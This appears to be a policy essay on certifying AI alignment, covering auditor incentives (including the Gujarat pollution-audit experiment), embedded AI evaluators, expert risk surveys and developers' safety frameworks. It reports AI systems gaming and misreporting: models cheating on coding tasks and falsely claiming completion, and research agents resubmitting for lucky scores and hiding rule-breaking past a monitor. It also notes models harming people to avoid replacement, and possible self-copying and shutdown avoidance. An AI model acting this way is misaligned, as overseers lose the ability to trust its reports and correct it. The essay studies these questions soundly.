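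This argument rests mostly on how AI systems are trained and used, with limited direct evidence. Bowkis and colleagues cite reports that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time on impossible coding tasks, and that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished such tasks in 29% of samples. These figures show that models produce misleading work under pressure, but because people caught those cases, they don't measure how often reviewers would miss an error in a safety assessment.

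Leike is more hopeful. He argues in *Alignment is not solved* that people don't need to align a superintelligence themselves, only to build a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they can trust to do it. People could still read and understand that model's work, because it would be in their own field. He also thinks researchers can make progress measurable in many areas. But he admits that Anthropic spent much of 2025 on methods for supervising difficult tasks that have no clear answers, and made little progress. The disagreement is largely about whether people who can read a piece of research can also judge it. Bowkis and colleagues think they often can't, even when humans wrote it.

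### Ten failures that people already knew how to measure

In August 2026 an experiment showed how well AI can do when success is easy to score. Anthropic reported that Claude had found fixes for ten kinds of alignment failure, including deception, flattery, privacy violations and obeying harmful instructions hidden in a document. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) gives the details.

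For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed ways to train a small model and shared their results. Each attempt had about 30 minutes on one specialised chip. The agents tried to improve the model's scores on three to five public benchmarks at once. The researchers rejected any method that significantly reduced the model's general abilities, and they kept a further benchmark hidden from the agents.

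The leading method beat the untrained model on that unseen benchmark for all ten failures. The gains also carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large, and audits with Petri showed improvement on almost every failure. This makes it unlikely that the agents had only learned to do well on particular tests. The main experiments used models with roughly two to seven billion parameters, far smaller than frontier models. However, agents working with Petri also reduced the ten failures in a model with 72 billion parameters.

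To compare the agents with humans, Chen and colleagues asked 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety to propose methods for seven of the failures. Each researcher had up to eight hours per idea. The agents found a method that beat the best human idea on all seven failures, taking an average of 6.4 hours to do so. Starting the agents from a human idea didn't improve their results.

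The comparison heavily favored the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The human researchers had to submit an idea without testing or revising it, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 scored attempts, some of which would have done well by luck. The comparison still shows that AI can try out many ideas cheaply. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers received $150 an hour.

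The agents also cheated occasionally. Chen and colleagues monitored 1,601 runs and excluded the 2.4% in which they detected cheating. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score, and others hid that they had broken a rule. The monitor that approved each method before training ran on Claude Opus 4.8, the same model as the agents. If the two shared a blind spot, the true rate of cheating could be higher.

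All of this is consistent with the argument of Bowkis and colleagues. Chen and colleagues cite that argument as a reason for choosing these ten failures, because they could judge each method by benchmarks fixed in advance, which leaves much less room for flawed human judgment. People had already decided what counted as deception or flattery and how to score it. Nobody asked the agents whether the ten benchmarks covered everything that matters about alignment, or whether a fix that worked on a small model would work on a superintelligence. A certifier would have to answer both questions, and on questions like these, Bowkis and colleagues expect AI to make errors that people miss.

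Researchers could test that prediction with another auditing game. They could plant a serious error in an AI-written safety assessment, mix that assessment with sound ones and ask experts to find the error. If the experts usually failed, a certifier would have good reason not to rely on such assessments, even if the AI was very good at fixing known failures.

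## Evidence on auditors paid by those they audit

The examiners in those experiments were trying to find the flaw. A third-party auditor paid by the developer may prefer not to find one, because a developer that dislikes one report can hire someone else to write the next. Economists have measured the effect of this incentive in an industry where they could check whether the auditors' reports were accurate.

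### Pollution audits in Gujarat

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment run with the environmental regulator of Gujarat, an industrial state in India. Since 1996, factories there with a high potential to pollute had been required to submit an audit every year. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. The auditor visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured the pollutants in the factory's waste water and chimney gases, and sent a report to the factory and the regulator.

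The system had formal safeguards. Audit teams had to renew their certificates every two years, no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify an auditor who filed false reports. But factories paid an average of only about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit cost roughly 40,000 rupees to carry out at the textile plants that made up most of the sample. Some auditors evidently saved money by skipping some of the measurements.

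The experiment covered 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for new rules, which changed four things:

- Each factory had to use an auditor whom the researchers had picked at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings. The auditors knew the percentage but not which readings the colleges would repeat.
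- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the colleges' readings. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The colleges also visited some factories still under the old rules, without warning the auditors. The auditors had reported that 7% of these factories were over the legal limit for suspended particles, such as soot and dust, but the colleges found that 59% were. Of the auditors' readings, 73% were just below the limit (between 75% and 100% of it), compared with 19% of the colleges' readings. Auditors who made up numbers seem to have picked ones that would pass without attracting attention.

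Across all pollutants, 55.7% of readings at these factories were within the limit, but the auditors reported that 84.5% were. If they never reported a reading within the limit as over it, only about 66% of passes were genuine. The regulator would have learned little from a pass, since more than half of all readings were within the limit anyway. The new rules made false passes about 80% less common, and by the same calculation about 92% of passes were then genuine.

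Firms that worked under both sets of rules at the same time were 18 percentage points less likely to report a pass at factories under the new rules, so a few dishonest firms can't explain the difference.

Factories under the new rules also cut their emissions by about 0.21 standard deviations on average, mostly by putting less pollution into water. Nearly all of the improvement came from the dirtiest factories, so the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to how the regulator enforced the limit. It rarely threatened to close a factory slightly over the limit, but when a reading was more than ten times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the power over 70% of the time.

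The experiment tested the four changes as a package, so it can't show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when pay for accuracy began, which suggests the pay helped, but every factory under the new rules got that change at the same time. The effect on emissions is less certain than the effect on honesty, because it shrinks to about 0.11 standard deviations when the most extreme 1% of readings are capped. The experiment lasted only two years, and auditors might eventually have learned to collude with the colleges. It is still unusually good evidence that how auditors get work and are paid affects whether they tell the truth.

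### Credit ratings

Credit-rating agencies have a similar conflict of interest. They judge how likely a borrower is to repay, and the borrower often pays for the rating. Duflo and colleagues cite work by Strobl and Xia, who compared the ratings that the same companies received from two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the company-paid agency plausibly had more business to lose.

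One would expect this if the money influenced the ratings, but nobody assigned companies or payment methods at random. The two agencies may have used different methods, and the companies that brought in the most business may have been harder to rate. The gap between the ratings also doesn't show which was right, since an agency paid by investors could be too harsh.

A study by Griffin and Tang comes closer to showing who was right. They examined one agency's ratings of collateralised debt obligations, the bundles of loans that did much of the damage in the 2008 financial crisis. An internal team that monitored these ratings was more accurate than the business-oriented team that issued them, and the difference predicted later downgrades. The agency apparently could have issued more accurate ratings than the ones it sold. This comparison can't show what would have happened if someone else had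 paid, but the Gujarat experiment can, at least for pollution.

### What the White House Accord asks of auditors

AI companies currently choose their own auditors. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company agreed to work with an outside auditor or evaluator to assess "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", according to the text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). A committee of the company's own board would receive the findings and make sure the company fixed any problems.

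The Accord is voluntary. It does not create a common government-appointed auditor or specify a single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The auditor clause does not settle who pays or allow the auditor to stop a release.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, adds that the Accord doesn't define who is qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, so a firm could help design a company's safety controls and then certify that they work. Desai runs a company that sells accredited AI audits and would gain from stricter standards, but she is right about the gap.

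The Accord includes none of the four changes that worked in Gujarat. It is even weaker than Gujarat's earlier system, in which auditors needed a certificate, could not keep the same client indefinitely and had to send their reports to a regulator.

### Whether the embedded evaluators are in place

On 12 September 2026, Amodei promised to bring independent evaluators into Anthropic with access like an employee's, and Altman promised the same at OpenAI. Both companies had begun by the end of November, but OpenAI's programme gave outsiders much less access than Altman had promised.

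The first evaluator Anthropic named was Accenture, a large consulting firm. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly and that the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture could lose far more than an audit fee by upsetting Anthropic, much like a rating agency with a valuable client.

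Anthropic also said it was discussing pilot projects in which nonprofits would use their own funding, and in October it gave six researchers from METR, a nonprofit, employee-level access. Jacob Krell, a security specialist quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, thinks six people cannot audit a frontier developer because they would spend most of their time keeping up with its documents, but he would still rather have them there than not.

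METR has shown that it will publish alarming findings. It investigated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research and estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before, probably mostly because of AI. But Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of what might slow this down, along with some of the findings that most influenced METR's conclusions about risk. Readers therefore could not check part of the argument themselves.

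OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks. The evaluator METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run (training in which a model learns from rewards). Transluce, another evaluator, will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help monitor training for problems. Apollo Research will assess whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice.

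Apollo's terms with OpenAI are the clearest example of what a developer will accept. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reports that six Apollo staff will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI can ask them to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it can't demand a cut just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can tell readers how the cuts weaken its case. These protections are useful and go well beyond anything in the Accord.

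The limits on access are more worrying. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, Apollo can examine only agreed claims, models and periods, and can speak only to staff OpenAI has authorised, though it can suggest others. It can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can verify it independently. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, complains in WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replies that there are no standards yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

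Employees may also be afraid to talk to outside evaluators. OpenAI dismissed three people in October for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them believe the reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to a CNBC report that Formosa Deportiva republished as *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. Even if OpenAI is right, employees who have read about the dismissals have a reason to be careful about what they tell evaluators.

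Some evaluators also have financial ties to AI companies. OpenAI had discussed buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, according to reporting by The Information cited in IT之家's *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*. They did not reach a deal, partly because Goodfire's managers thought the company would be worth more in the long run if it stayed independent and sold its technology to several developers. Anthropic invested $1 million in Goodfire in 2025. Goodfire may do excellent work, but its possible customers and buyers include the companies it might have to criticise.

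Changing who pays would remove only part of the conflict of interest. An evaluator that takes no money from a developer still needs the developer's permission to access its models, and an organisation that exists to study frontier models can't do much without that access. The threat of losing it could influence an evaluator much like the threat of losing a fee. A legal right of access would address this better than a grant would.

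### State laws on private verifiers

California's legislature has passed two bills on private AI auditors. Both were awaiting the governor's decision when OpenAI endorsed them on 9 September 2026. According to Lehane (2026), writing for OpenAI in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, SB 813 would set up a process for designating independent organisations qualified to assess AI risks. AB 1405 would require AI auditors to register and would set rules on their independence, transparency and accountability.

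SB 813 covers who can assess AI risks, and AB 1405 covers how auditors behave. In Lehane's summary, neither bill requires a verifier to establish whether a model is aligned. He also doesn't mention a public fund to pay verifiers or any power for them to stop a release.

Lehane lists Illinois's SB 315 among the state measures OpenAI has supported, and Connecticut's HB 5222 is another state proposal on private verification. Whether such a law still lets the developer choose, pay and ignore its verifiers matters more than whether it mentions independent verifiers.

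Registers and qualifications are worth having, since a developer could otherwise hire anyone. But Gujarat already had certified auditors with rules of conduct, and nearly three in ten of the readings they submitted were false passes. If the California bills leave developers to choose and pay their auditors, there is little reason to expect much better results. AB 1405's rules on independence would help more if they restricted who can pay an auditor and what other business an auditor can do with the developer it audits.

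### What AI auditors could be tested against

Most of these arrangements check a developer's procedures. The Accord's auditor, for example, checks whether the safety controls work as intended, which they could all do even if a model has a hidden flaw that none of them was designed to detect. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar criticism of AI assurance generally. It calls for independent certificates based on what AI systems do in the real world, much as people trust a car partly because of its record on the road. This would suit many ordinary products, but it would be much less useful for superintelligence, where it might be impossible to recover from the first bad outcome.

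Apollo's work at OpenAI comes closest to checking alignment itself. It will test four claims: that training did not reward subversion, that models do not attempt it under demanding tests, that they have not attempted it inside the company, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. Even strong evidence for all four would cover only particular models over a particular period, so it would support the release claim far better than the method claim.

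The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, a nonprofit founded by the former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage, has proposed grading audits by how much assurance they provide. Its scale runs from short audits of particular systems to continuous checks that would remain reliable even if the developer tried to deceive the auditor. These grades would make it harder for a company to present a brief, narrow review as a full audit. OpenAI's four-month pilot with Apollo would be closer to the bottom of this scale than the top.

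Part of the Gujarat reforms would be easy to copy. Developers could pay into a common fund, and an outside body could use it to hire evaluators and assign them at random. There are far fewer capable AI evaluators than there were pollution auditors in Gujarat, where 42 firms took part in the first year, but even a random choice among four or five would stop a developer from picking the most lenient. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's affairs, as an evaluator of a frontier developer surely would.

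Back-checks are harder to copy in AI auditing. In Gujarat, a second team could measure the same chimney with the same kind of instrument, typically ten days later. No instrument measures alignment, so a second auditor who disagreed with the first might be the one who was wrong. The lack of an instrument also makes it hard to pay auditors for accuracy.

Random checks also work best when there are many things to check. Each reading had a 20% chance of being repeated, so if an auditor invented ten readings, there was about an 89% chance that the colleges would repeat at least one of them. A frontier developer might have only one major audit a year, and a 20% chance of a repeat would leave that audit unchecked four years out of five. A second team would need to repeat the important parts of every audit.

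An AI regulator may be able to test auditors without being able to measure alignment. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal in which an employer secretly changes something and checks whether the person monitoring it reports the change. The regulator could do this with the models from auditing games, by giving an auditor several models and secretly including one with a planted flaw. An auditor who didn't report the flaw would have lacked either the skill to find it or the honesty to disclose it, and the regulator might struggle to tell which. The test would also provide little evidence about how auditors would handle flaws that nobody knows how to plant.

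Even an honest auditor needs someone to act on the report. The dirtiest factories in Gujarat had reason to clean up because the regulator could cut off their electricity. An AI auditor under the Accord would report a dangerous model to the board of the company that built it, and the board could release the model anyway.

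## What surveys show about expert disagreement

A government that doesn't trust a company's board to act on an audit could ask AI researchers directly how dangerous they think the technology is. Several organisations have polled researchers on this, and their answers varied widely in every poll.

### Polls of AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed the field since 2016, runs the largest of these polls. In September 2026 it published results from a survey it had conducted in December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the group emailed 19,874 addresses belonging to researchers who had published at six leading AI conferences and journals in 2023. About 10% replied, and 1,580 people remained after AI Impacts removed those it had invited by mistake.

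In one question, respondents estimated how likely future AI advances are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10% and the mean was 18.3%. Hanania points out in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that respondents disagreed widely, with a quarter answering 1% or less and another quarter answering 25% or more.

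The median had been 5% in the previous survey, from 2023. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the middle 90% of the 1,321 answers in 2023 ranged from 0% to 70%. The median may have doubled because researchers became more worried, or because different people replied.

The low response rate is a serious weakness. Across three versions of the question in the latest survey, 51% of respondents put the risk at 10% or more. Since nine in ten of those invited never replied, the share among everyone invited could in principle be anywhere from about 5% to about 95%. The true share is very unlikely to be near either end, but it can't be determined from the answers alone. A reader who commented on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace, 2024), a summary of the 2023 results, suspected that researchers who weren't worried about AI had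 ignored the invitation. AI Impacts thinks its latest sample also has too few people from frontier developers, which publish less than they used to. These people have the best access to the models, and it is hard to guess whether their answers would raise or lower the result.

Wording changes some answers by decades. In the latest survey, respondents saw a 50% chance of machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. They saw the same chance of every occupation being automated by 2098, though the two events sound nearly the same. Answers about extinction seem to depend less on wording. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, three of the four versions of that question in 2023 had a median of 5%, and the other had a median of 10%.

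The choice of respondents can matter much more. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that, before the event started, a Harvard audience gave a median of about 50% to almost the same question. These people had chosen to attend, and they answered at least two years after the researchers did.

Two small polls from the autumn of 2026 also found researchers divided. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes one of them, a poll of 103 researchers by the news site Cybernews in early October. Around 30% thought it very plausible that a self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and about 8% thought it not plausible at all. Nearly half expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run.

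The Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk of extinction, or a comparable loss of human control, before 2050. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that three mathematics professors put the risk between 60% and 80%, while others considered the evidence for a catastrophe very weak. A third group thought that nobody knew enough to estimate it. This last view is reasonable, but surveys that ask only for a number don't record it.

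Experts also still disagree after seeing one another's reasoning. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a study from late 2025 in which 272 experts rated 24 risks over three rounds. They gave 18 of the risks more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, but a financial loss of $100 billion was enough to count as a catastrophe. When the experts named their top three concerns, no risk appeared on more than 26.8% of the lists, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*.

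AI models' answers vary much less than people's. Kauk asked 241 language models the AI Impacts question, and the middle 90% of their answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. Kauk thinks the models were probably echoing their training data, including published surveys. An official who consulted several chatbots could easily infer a consensus that doesn't exist.

None of these polls asked alignment researchers, as a group, whether the problem is solved, and an extinction estimate is a poor substitute. A researcher might answer 1% because she thinks alignment is easy or because she expects superintelligence to be a century away. One reader of Hanania's essay suggested that some optimists assume governments will ban the technology in time. If so, a certifier could not use their low estimates to justify lifting a ban, because those estimates depend on it.

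*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found two broad camps, one seeing AI as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable agent. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI leads to catastrophe.) Most of the experts (78%) agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AIs with very different goals would all tend to seek things like resources and self-preservation. The least worried experts knew the least about such ideas. Perhaps they would worry more if they learned the arguments, or perhaps they had skipped the literature because they already found it implausible.

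### Eight weeks of argument

The Forecasting Research Institute has tested whether learning the other side's arguments changes people's minds. In a tournament it ran in 2022, the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%. The median was 0.38% among superforecasters, who have outstanding records of predicting events such as elections and wars, usually no more than a year or two ahead. Neither group persuaded the other much, and critics suspected that many participants had barely encountered the arguments before.

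The institute therefore brought together a smaller group for much longer in April and May 2023, a project that Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. Eleven participants were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the risk of extinction below 1%. The other eleven were AI safety researchers and generalists whom the institute expected to put the risk of an existential catastrophe above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, had recommended some of this second group.

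The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the typical concerned participant spent 31. They debated on an online forum, and every two weeks each of them had a video call with someone from the other side. On these calls they summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their minds about the risk by 2100. The participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes.

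| Group | Median at start | Median at end | Range at end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

After eight weeks, the most worried sceptic still gave a lower estimate than the least worried member of the concerned group. The odds implied by the two groups' medians differed by a factor of about 333 at the start and 208 at the end. Much of that narrowing had little to do with the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, three of them because policymakers and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously after OpenAI released GPT-4.

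Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well. Rosenberg and colleagues call this moderate evidence. It doesn't show that the unworried experts in Field's survey would also stay unworried, since people willing to spend 80 hours on a question aren't typical.

The two groups didn't mainly disagree about the next few years either. One of their best cruxes was whether METR or a similar organisation would find, before 2030, that an AI had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Sceptics tended to distrust theoretical arguments but said a real demonstration would worry them, while the concerned participants would become somewhat less worried if years went by without one. But Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned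 participant only from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

The questions most likely to change the concerned participants' minds were mostly about progress in alignment, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and AIs that seek power in harmful ways. A breakthrough in alignment research could therefore reassure the concerned group but do little to change the sceptics' views.

Much of the disagreement was about speed. Both groups thought it very likely that AI would outperform humans in nearly all economically important fields by 2100. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, to a wider set of disasters over the next thousand years, including large falls in population or well-being. But the groups differed on when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The median forecast was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the sceptics.

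The two groups arrived at these dates through different ideas about how to make predictions. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and some thought that killing every human would remain hard even for an advanced AI. The concerned group started from the extinction of many large mammals after humans arrived on most continents, and was more willing to trust arguments with many steps.

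One of the most informative cruxes for each group was whether its own peers would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is mostly because people expect peers they trust to change their views only for a good reason. That is sensible, but it also means that the eleven people in each group are not really independent judges.

The institute chose the experiment's 22 participants because they disagreed, so they were more polarised than the field as a whole. They also finished in 2023, long before AI agents broke into another company. The sceptics had asked for demonstrations of roughly this kind, so their estimates might be higher today, although those agents did not do everything that the METR question described.

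The definition of an existential catastrophe is also a problem for anyone interested in alignment, because it covers only extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. An AI that took control and kept billions of people alive would not count. One concerned participant lowered their estimate of catastrophe partly by moving probability to this kind of takeover, so they had not necessarily become less worried about losing control.

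### What this means for waiting

A government that refused to act until people like these agreed could wait for decades. They had the time, help and goodwill to settle their differences, but mostly they only identified them. The rest of the field could block a strict rule such as Vickers's 95% without being as polarised, because a quarter of the researchers in the latest AI Impacts survey put the risk of extinction or something similar at 25% or more.

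Experts who disagree about the odds may still agree on a decision. For illustration, suppose a government treated the two final medians as estimates of the chance that alignment is unsolved, although they are not quite that. At 20%, it should wait if a false declaration is more than 4 times as bad as needless delay. At 0.12%, it should wait if a false declaration is more than about 832 times as bad. The two estimates lead to different decisions only when the ratio falls between those thresholds, and someone who thinks human extinction is thousands of times worse than a delay would wait in either case.

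Some of the sceptics reasoned similarly. One said that a 1% risk was "a high risk", and another thought governments should respond the same way to a 1% chance of most of humanity dying as to a 25% chance.

This agreement helps only with the decision to wait. If alignment were solved, the concerned group might take years to accept it, causing needless delay. A certifier could reduce that risk by asking researchers now, before anyone has a result to defend, what evidence would change their minds. The collaboration was much better at listing such evidence than at reaching agreement.

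### Where leading researchers stand

Some individuals have changed their minds a great deal. In January 2026 David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, lowered his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. Transformer reports that he assumed no further progress on alignment in the new estimate. He thinks current models are more aligned than he had expected.

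Adrià Garriga-Alonso went further and left his AI safety job in December 2025, seeing "no point" in more speculative alignment work. He thinks current methods will be enough because models learn a good deal about human values from their training text, and developers can fail many times and learn from each failure. He also thinks no new model will suddenly gain a decisive advantage over everyone else, because training is expensive and progress has been very smooth.

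Jan Leike is more guardedly optimistic. In early 2025, several new models cheated and deceived in tests, which made him nervous enough to write a memo about it inside Anthropic. He says the memo aged badly. He writes in *Alignment is not solved* that fairly simple changes to training reduced one kind of failure, in which a model harms people to reach a goal or avoid replacement, to "essentially 0" from Claude Sonnet 4.5 onwards. For superintelligence, he still hopes to solve alignment by handing the problem to a trusted AI researcher.

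Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who has worked on alignment at OpenAI, doubts the plan to have AI solve alignment. He argued in *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) that alignment is improving, but too slowly to keep up with the rising stakes. Dishonesty and reward hacking (scoring well without doing the intended task) are among the problems that remain. He thinks solving them will take many rounds of experiments, with AI as a useful assistant but not "a magic bullet". He also expects developers to keep giving AI increasingly dangerous work in the meantime.

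Evan Hubinger works at the same company as Leike, with access to the same models, and agrees with him that the remaining problem is overseeing systems smarter than people. He also shares some of the optimists' faith in trial and error, and values experiments with deliberately misaligned models because they let researchers practise. Yet he is evidently less hopeful than Leike. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that he puts the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10%.

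Geoffrey Irving, who used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, is even more pessimistic. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports that he estimates the risk of extinction at about 50%, with no time limit. In August 2026 he debated Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superintelligence for more than twenty years and fears that developers won't have enough time for trial and error.

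These estimates can't be averaged directly because they answer different questions. Hubinger's covers ten years, and Irving's has no end date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave 70% within three years, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, thinks international coordination and heavy investment in safety could lower the risk from misalignment to 7%. Williams and Greenblatt might disagree much less than it seems, because their estimates assume different conditions.

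Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, warned in September of a "meaningful risk" of losing control irreversibly "in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). By November he was on OpenAI's board and, speaking for himself, said there was a reasonable chance of a disaster within six months that would kill very large numbers of people or overthrow the government.

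Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) calls the idea of such an early disaster an outlier, even among people who fear extinction. Several of the loudest warnings also came from a small circle. Christiano is married to Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who issued a similar warning, and both were responding partly to METR's report on Anthropic. Zvi Mowshowitz takes the danger seriously in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, but worries that some people are treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome rather than a possibility.

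### What new evidence could settle

Disputes about what AI can do are the easiest to settle. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel about the Millennium Prize Problems, which are famous open questions in mathematics. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that a quarter of the experts gave AI an 81% chance of solving one by 2040, and another quarter gave it only 30%. Claude's part in proving the Riemann Hypothesis, one of those problems, seems to have settled the question 14 years early. But that result favours an expert who said 81% over one who said 30% by only 2.7 to 1, and it isn't direct evidence about whether Claude is aligned.

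Much of Garriga-Alonso's case depends on the speed of progress, which can also be measured. If AI is now making AI research much faster, as METR concluded, developers may have fewer chances to learn from failure than he expects. Anthropic's cuts to METR's report have frustrated people on both sides. One sceptic complained that the report "is missing too much", and Cotra agreed that the debate urgently needs more and better evidence. Both sides want the same data, which a company could publish or a regulator could demand.

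Barak finds it encouraging that models don't appear to scheme or collude much, since developers can then use some models to monitor others. Catching a frontier model in a serious, sustained deception would damage his case more than finding none would support it because, as he says, alignment would be hard even to measure if models became schemers. Better auditing games would make finding none stronger evidence.

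Experiments could also test part of Leike and Barak's dispute over AI researchers. If experts reliably caught errors planted in AI-written safety assessments, Leike would have a stronger case that people can supervise an AI researcher about as capable as themselves. That result would not show what happens once the AI researcher has built a system far more capable than itself or its supervisors.

Beyond that point, the disagreement is mostly about systems nobody has seen. Garriga-Alonso expects failures to stay small enough to recover from, and Yudkowsky fears there won't be time to recover. Greenblatt thinks oversight has so far worked better than he expected, but that "lots of stuff starts breaking down" once models are very superhuman. A long run of small, fixable failures would fit both Garriga-Alonso's view and Greenblatt's.

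A certifier could make some of this disagreement testable by asking each researcher to name the weakest model on which they expect today's methods to fail, and to describe the failure. If someone expects failure in models only slightly better than today's, the next release or two would provide evidence, but if they expect it only after models far surpass humans, nobody could safely test that prediction beforehand.

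## How AI developers have judged their own models

AI developers decide whether each finished model is safe enough to release without waiting for researchers to agree, and many do this under rules they wrote themselves. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examines the rules of twelve companies and notes that new laws increasingly treat such documents as a way to hold companies to account. A developer that writes its own rules may therefore be writing part of the standard that a regulator will later apply to it.

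Verdicts under these rules concern the release claim, so they provide little direct evidence about superintelligence. They are still the best record of how developers behave as certifiers when their money and deadlines are at stake.

### Who decides at Anthropic

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months on its public models and some internal ones, following the procedure in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The company's own experts draft the report, and other employees look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development or release can go ahead. After deciding, they inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body.

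The board and the Trust have to approve the report themselves only if the decision rests largely on marginal risk, the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the danger rivals' models already pose. That argument needs extra scrutiny because it could justify almost anything if rivals were reckless enough.

Anthropic must bring in an outside reviewer only when a report covers a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. The public version must also omit so much that outsiders couldn't judge the conclusions. The reviewer can't have a financial interest in Anthropic and is free to publish criticism, but receives the report after the chief executive has approved it and can't block anything. According to Anthropic's change log (2026), since April the Trust can also request a review and must approve the choice of reviewers.

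Employees can read the unredacted reports. They can also report breaches of the policy anonymously, and Anthropic promises to protect them from retaliation. But an employee who thinks a risk rated "low" is actually high is disagreeing with an assessment, not reporting a breach, and the policy gives her no formal way to make the chief executive respond. The yearly outside compliance review has the same limit, because it checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures, not whether the assessments were right.

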